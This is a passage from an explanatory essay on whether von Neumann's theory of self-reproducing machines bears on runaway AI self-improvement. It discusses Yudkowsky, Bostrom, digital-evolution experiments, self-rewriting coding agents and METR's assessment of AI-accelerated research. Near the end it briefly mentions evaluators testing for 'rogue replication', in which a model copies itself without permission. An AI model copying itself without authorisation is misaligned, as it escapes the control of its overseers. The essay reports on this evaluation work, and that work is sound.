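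Yampolskiy left out von Neumann's caveats, which matters more than the dates. A few sentences before the one Yampolskiy quotes, von Neumann said, "We do not now know what complication is, or how to measure it". In the sentence right after the quoted one, he said the whole matter would be vague until somebody found a correct definition. Without these caveats, the quoted sentence, which refers to a "completely decisive property of complexity", sounds like a report of a finding. Readers who have just seen Good's definition may also take "higher potentialities" to mean greater intelligence.

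The sentence doesn't describe recursive self-improvement as Yampolskiy defines it, which requires a system to get better at improving itself. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count, but adding more of a kind the system already has doesn't. By the same standard, making more copies of a machine doesn't count. A line of ever more complex machines would count only if the later ones were also better at making improvements, which von Neumann didn't claim.

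In fairness to Yampolskiy, the quotation is only historical background in his introduction. His classification of self-improving software would be the same without it.

Later in the conference paper, Yampolskiy asked whether some parts of a self-improving system, such as its goals or the module that checks its changes, have to stay the same from one version to the next. He compared them to stretches of DNA that many related species share almost unchanged. The theory could have helped him with this question. In von Neumann's design, the constructor, copier and control are somewhat like those stretches of DNA. Most changes to them stop reproduction, so the lines that survive are those in which they still work. But the design doesn't protect the extra device D in this way. If a machine's goals were stored in D, a random change to them would be inherited like any other change that left the descendants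 able to reproduce. A self-improving system would therefore need some other way to keep its goals.

### Yudkowsky's threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, is probably the best-known advocate of the argument from recursive self-improvement, and he doesn't rely on von Neumann's theory. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* reproduces a central passage from a chapter he published in 2008. He argues there that a smarter AI would be better at writing the functions of its own mind, so it could rewrite itself to become smarter still, which would make it better at the next rewrite. He cites Good's 1965 paper for this argument.

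Yudkowsky adds that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence on reaching "some threshold of criticality". He explains this with an example from nuclear physics, although the phrase sounds like von Neumann's critical size. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was on average 1.0006 times as large as the one before. Over 10,000 generations, that factor multiplies the number of neutrons by about 400, while a factor of 0.9994 would divide it by about 400. Yudkowsky suggests that it could matter just as much whether one improvement to an AI leads on average to slightly more or slightly fewer than one further improvement.

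Von Neumann's threshold concerns how complicated a machine must be to build others at least as complicated, while Yudkowsky's concerns how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky's is a version of premise 4, that the gains from one generation to the next do not shrink too fast. A machine could be far above von Neumann's threshold and still below Yudkowsky's if each improvement it made led to fewer than one more.

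His longer treatment, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), also starts from Good. It examines how much a mind gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself, and looks for evidence in human evolution, economic growth and the history of computing. The evidence is hard to interpret, but it bears on whether gains will shrink, a question that automata theory doesn't address.

More recent work has followed Good and Yudkowsky. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, begins with Good's argument and takes the term "recursive self-improvement" from a text Yudkowsky wrote in 2001. It applies the term even where people still do almost all the design work on the next AI. Self-reproduction isn't necessary under that definition, because the process can begin before machines do much of the design work, let alone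 all of the building.

### Copying after superintelligence

Self-reproduction matters much more in writing about how civilisations might spread through space. In 1974 Michael Arbib suggested that an intelligent species could send out self-reproducing machines to contact others. According to *More Recent Developments*, the machines would copy themselves at regular distances so that they did not thin out as they spread outward in a sphere. Each machine would have to become four every time the sphere's radius doubled, because its surface would then be four times as large.

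Frank Tipler's "von Neumann probes" of 1980 would use the materials of another solar system to build more probes and whatever else their makers wanted. Tipler argued that a single probe would give the species that controlled it access to all of that system's resources. He expected any species that travelled or communicated between the stars to develop this technology eventually. Since we see no sign of such probes here, he concluded that no such species exists.

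Copying appealed to him because it multiplies probes so quickly. Starting from a single probe, 37 doublings produce about 137 billion, enough to send one to each of 100 billion stars. If each doubling took 1,000 years, this would take 37,000 years. But the Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would need about a million years to cross it. Because travel would take far longer than copying, faster copying would hardly speed up the expansion.

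Tipler used the machine that von Neumann's theory describes, which can build copies of itself and anything else for which it has instructions and parts. Its makers would send any improvements by radio.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also wrote about von Neumann probes in *Superintelligence* (2014). He estimated that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of reach, and that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10²⁰. He used these figures to show how much a technologically mature civilisation could control, and so how much might depend on the goals of the first superintelligence.

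The probes play no part in his explanation of how a superintelligence would arise. For that, he wrote

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving further.

Nick Bostrom called the effort put into improving an AI "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". If the AI contributes more of the effort as it gets smarter, improvement can speed up. If the difficulty rises just as fast, the rate stays the same. Copying could add to the effort by putting more AI systems to work, but von Neumann's theory doesn't show how much that would help.

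The physicist Max Tegmark put the events in the same order in *Life 3.0* (2017). In one scenario, described in *More Recent Developments*, superintelligent AI already exists when the probes set out. A probe prepares a distant planet for people and builds another superintelligence there, perhaps with information sent from home. The new AI then assembles human embryos or even adults, so no people have to travel there.

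Tegmark also defined life partly by its ability to replicate, but he divided its history into stages according to what living things can redesign. Bacteria can't redesign their bodies or their behaviour within a lifetime. People can learn new behaviour, and a future form of life could redesign its body as well. Life replicates at all three stages, and as in Bostrom's account, improvement comes from the ability to design.

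### Recent claims about AI models and robots

Some recent writers connect von Neumann directly to today's AI. You On AI Field Guide's *Von Neumann Self-Reproducing Automata*, an online reference page, compares a trained AI model to the tape in his self-reproducing automaton, because a computer can copy the model as data and also run it as instructions. The comparison is good up to a point. A model is a file of numbers, and a computer can copy the file without using it to produce answers.

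The tape describes how to build a whole machine, including the equipment that reads the tape, but the file doesn't describe the computer that runs it. Somebody has to supply that computer and the program that does the copying.

A line of AI models can also accumulate improvements more easily than a line of von Neumann's machines. If one of his machines improves one of its working parts, its offspring don't inherit the improvement unless something also records it on the tape. Further training that improves an AI model changes the file itself, so every later copy includes the improvement. However, the file doesn't include what a model has picked up only during a conversation, so an improvement of that kind is lost unless someone stores it separately or uses it in training.

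The You On AI Field Guide goes further and calls a machine that builds a more capable successor "the limiting case" of self-reproduction. A limiting case is approached by pushing some quantity to an extreme, as a polygon approaches a circle when it is given more and more sides. But pushing self-reproduction to an extreme doesn't produce better successors, because faster copying only gives more machines of the same kind and more accurate copying makes them more alike. A better successor also requires something that finds improvements and writes them into the description, which von Neumann's construction allows but doesn't provide.

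The page also credits von Neumann with having "identified a complexity threshold" and treats his theory as the foundation for understanding AI's acceleration. But he only guessed where the threshold was, and he gave no rate of growth above it, so his theory can't show whether the growth would accelerate. Zhang and colleagues more carefully called their own comparison with language models a structural analogy.

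Self-reproduction is more relevant to forecasts about robots that build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how advanced AI might first direct human workers, then run fully automated robot factories, and later use nanotechnology. In this forecast, as in Bostrom's and Tegmark's, advanced AI comes before self-reproducing machines. Von Neumann's proof supports the modest assumption that it is logically possible for machines to build all the machines they need. How fast such an industry could double depends on mining, energy, construction times and other practical matters, which he left out of his model.

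## Has runaway growth in complexity been seen in any artificial system?

No artificial system has yet shown the unending growth in complexity that von Neumann thought could become "explosive". Since the 1950s, researchers have built many kinds of program that copy themselves with mutations. These have tended to improve for a while and then level off. AI models are improving much faster and now help speed up their own development, but they do not reproduce in von Neumann's sense.

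### Numbers that copy themselves

Nils Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian scientist, ran the first computer experiments of this kind on a machine that von Neumann's group had built at Princeton. He arrived in January 1953 and worked at night, when the computer was not running defence calculations.

He had already tried a simpler version by hand on graph paper. It used a row of squares, each either empty or containing a small whole number. At every step, each number copied itself as many squares along as its value, in the direction set by its sign, so a 3 put another 3 three squares away. If two numbers copied themselves into the same square, a different number appeared there as a mutation.

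These numbers met both of von Neumann's requirements for self-reproduction, since they copied themselves and passed on mutations. But *From Idea to Reality* quotes Barricelli's verdict that, however many mutations occurred, the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". A mutation could only turn one number into another, because a number had nothing like von Neumann's extra device D for evolution to work on.

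At Princeton, Barricelli changed the rule so that a number could copy itself only with help from another number nearby. Groups of numbers that helped one another appeared and spread, and over thousands of generations one dominant kind replaced another. Some groups were parasites. He made successful groups compete and concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive.

In 1959 and 1960, he used a computer in New York to test whether such groups could get better at a task he chose. He treated sixteen of the numbers in each group as a strategy for a simple game called Tac Tix. When two groups competed to copy themselves into the same place, a game between them decided the winner. In several runs, the share of groups that played with any skill went up. But the results varied, and in at least one run a parasite evolved and disrupted its host's further improvement.

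Results in the game determined which groups spread, but Barricelli had designed the game and the way of reading a strategy, and had given the numbers their ability to copy themselves. *From Idea to Reality* describes a later objection that a fixed game limits evolution because it does not evolve along with its players. Barricelli seems to have seen this problem. In 1987 he suggested letting the groups evolve structures such as membranes, which would help them under the general rules of their world, but he left the programming to somebody else.

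### Tierra, Avida and the plateau

In 1991 the ecologist Tom Ray described Tierra, a system in which the organisms are computer programs. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself and let its descendants compete for memory and processor time. Occasional copying errors produced variants. Programs that copied themselves quickly left more descendants, without anyone scoring them.

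In Tierra, Ray saw faster and more efficient copiers evolve, along with small parasites that could not reproduce alone and used a neighbour's copying code. He had written neither, so Tierra did produce something new. But shorter programs can be copied faster, and the parasites saved space by leaving out the code for reproduction. Selection for quick copying can therefore make programs simpler, whereas von Neumann hoped to explain how complexity could grow.

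In Avida, a later system that researchers still use, programs can gain an advantage by becoming more complicated. Tens of thousands of them can occupy a grid, one to a square. The experimenters choose computing tasks, and a program that solves one receives extra processor time, which lets it copy itself sooner. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* that the copy instruction is built in, so solving a task leads directly to faster reproduction.

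*More Recent Developments* concluded that, by 2020, no artificial system had come close to life's ability to keep producing innovations, which researchers call open-ended evolution. After an initial burst of activity, the systems tended to settle into a fairly stable state and produce nothing new. They had copying, heritable mutation and selection, but these were not enough to keep them innovating. A much larger experiment might do better, since life on Earth has had billions of years and a whole planet.

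### Copiers that arise from random code

Ray had to write his first self-copying program, but such programs can also appear without anyone designing them. John Koza found some in the 1990s by random search. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues showed that such programs can arise when short random programs repeatedly run together and overwrite one another, even if nothing rewards copying. Cicala and colleagues built on that experiment to see whether self-copying programs would also evolve to solve problems.

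They began with 2¹⁹ = 524,288 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of code for the Z80, a simple processor. They divided the programs among 32 grids and gave each grid its own polynomial to calculate, such as x² + 3x. (This polynomial is only an illustration.) Each round had three stages:

1. Every program had a 1 in 64 chance of a mutation, which replaced one of its bytes with a random one.
2. Each program tried to calculate its polynomial for three inputs. A program that failed had a 0.3 chance of going on to the next stage. One that succeeded had a chance of 1 − 0.3 × (steps taken ÷ 512), so a program that took 256 steps had a chance of 0.85.
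3. The computer joined each program that went on to a partner, ran the combined code, and split the result into two new programs.

At the third stage, a program spread only if its own code happened to write a copy of it over its partner, because the computer did no copying itself.

Programs that could both copy themselves and solve problems evolved reliably over a million rounds. The first successful copiers used all 32 of their bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of tasks solved fell. Then a more compact kind took over that used a single instruction to copy a whole block of memory. This left most of its bytes free, and the number of tasks solved began to rise.

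In von Neumann's terms, the first copiers had no room for a device D, which he kept separate from the machinery of reproduction. The experiment supports that separation, because abilities accumulated only once copying left space for them. The pressure to solve tasks also made the compact copiers take over sooner.

Whether programs solved the harder tasks depended on how the experimenters arranged the grids. When programs could not move between grids, they solved nothing harder than straight-line formulas. When one pairing in twenty could draw a partner from any grid, solutions to easy tasks spread and became starting points for harder ones. Cicala and colleagues also had all half a million programs work on one task at a time. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest, and giving credit for near misses did not help.

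The experiment by Cicala and colleagues did not get past the plateau. They acknowledge a ceiling on what their programs can do, partly because no program can be longer than 32 bytes. With 64 grids instead of 32, some programs managed polynomials up to the sixth degree, but people had to provide the additional tasks. Longer programs and more varied problems might raise the ceiling again, but the system still wouldn't keep finding new problems for itself.

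Another of their results fits less well with the idea that self-reproduction drives improvement. In a second version, the computer copied the programs exactly, so they didn't need copying code of their own. These programs solved more of the harder tasks than programs that had to evolve their own copying, because copying took up space and sometimes went wrong. The programs that evolved their own copying did, however, reach solutions by a wider variety of routes.

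### Agents that rewrite their own code

Coding agents choose their own changes, while the computer does the copying. A coding agent is a language model plus an ordinary program that gives the model tools, such as running commands and editing files. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had such agents rewrite this program. Their system makes each change and then tests it, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof first.

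1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive may be chosen.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The result is a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
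4. Agents that can still edit code join the archive. The system discards the rest, which are much like von Neumann's sterile mutants.

The run lasted 80 rounds and took about two weeks. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. Later agents could, for example, view part of a file instead of all of it, and make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The improvements also helped when the researchers put other language models into the agents.

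| Language model in the agent | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The most important evidence comes from a repeat of the experiment in which Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the first agent make all the changes, instead of letting improved agents make them. The gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the later agents were better than the first at designing agents, which is premise 3 of the runaway argument. In Myhill's line of theorem provers, the later provers were no better than the earlier ones at designing their successors.

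However, the agents could change only part of the process. People supplied the tests, the rule for choosing parents and the language model, which handled most of the reasoning and stayed the same throughout. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say the model limits what their system can achieve, and they leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. They suggest that later versions might also retrain the model.

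They also assume that an agent good at programming tasks will be good at improving itself. That is plausible, since both involve editing code, but an agent could score well and still have poor descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses this by measuring how productive an agent's whole branch of the family tree is. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a problem.

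Newer systems called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls them "fully open-ended" and reports gains in several fields. "Open-ended" fairly describes what these agents are allowed to change, but it does not show that they can keep improving indefinitely, an ability Tierra and Avida lack.

### AI that speeds up AI research

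In AI companies the language model itself improves, because researchers use current models to help build the next ones. The best public evidence on how much this helps is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

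Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in that earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

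METR was confident that the current acceleration was not caused by faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But Zinner (2026) notes in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that METR was much less sure of the cause than of the trend.

The loop depends on researchers, who can try more ideas because models write code and help run experiments. Experiments and benchmarks show which ideas help, and the company uses those in the next model, which is then a better assistant. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life".

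If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, first notes that progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Better methods in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that

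rate of finding better methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the rate takes 2² = 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times. Cotra then raises her estimate to about ten, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic employees informally put the figure at about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers are rough, and the answer would change if labour and computing power did not matter equally.

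A runaway would require the pace to keep rising, so a doubled pace alone does not qualify. Cotra's calculation offers some reason to think the pace might keep rising. As ideas get harder to find, AI has to contribute more just to maintain the doubled pace. If Anthropic has maintained it for months, the gains are not yet shrinking as quickly as in the example where improvement stopped at 21%. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

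Outsiders cannot check much of this, which is the main reason for caution. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The tasks also have clear right answers, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

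Epoch AI also found an earlier acceleration, at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. These models are trained to work through a problem before answering. The newer speed-up that METR found comes on top of this one-off jump, because METR's comparison period runs until October 2025 and so already includes the first year or so of reasoning models.

The speed-up surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a figure of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Using newer data on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. These tests can show that models are improving,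 but not how much of the improvement is due to AI.

Anthropic's case is better evidence than anything from the study of self-copying programs that machines get better at design (premise 3) and that the gains do not shrink too fast (premise 4). It doesn't yet meet the definition of runaway improvement because people still direct the research, but it could if AI takes over the parts people now do.

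### Does any of this depend on von Neumann?

The experiments with self-copying programs do not refute von Neumann's conjecture. He said growth in complexity could become explosive if somebody arranged the process properly, and perhaps nobody has. The experiments also do not test his critical size, since a 32-byte program can reproduce only because a processor does most of the copying. But they do count against the stronger idea that complexity will keep growing once machines can reproduce and mutate, because Barricelli's first numbers did both without developing into anything more complex than numbers.

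Self-improving AI doesn't depend on von Neumann's proof. A mistake in the proof would not change the coding agents' scores or slow the improvement of Anthropic's models, because nothing in either case has to build a machine or copy itself. Evaluators also assess whether language models could copy themselves without permission, a risk that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* calls "rogue replication", but copying alone would not make a model better.

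The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles von Neumann's suggestion, in his unfinished manuscript, that a machine might rewrite its own description in response to experience. An agent studies its test results and edits its code, and its offspring inherit the edit. Von Neumann never worked out how a machine would know which changes to make. In this system, a language model trained largely on human writing proposes the changes, and tests written by people help identify the good ones. Both the model and the tests bring in information from outside, so the limit on what a closed line of machines can contain does not apply. Zhang, Hu and colleagues cite Good and Schmidhuber for early theories of self-improvement.
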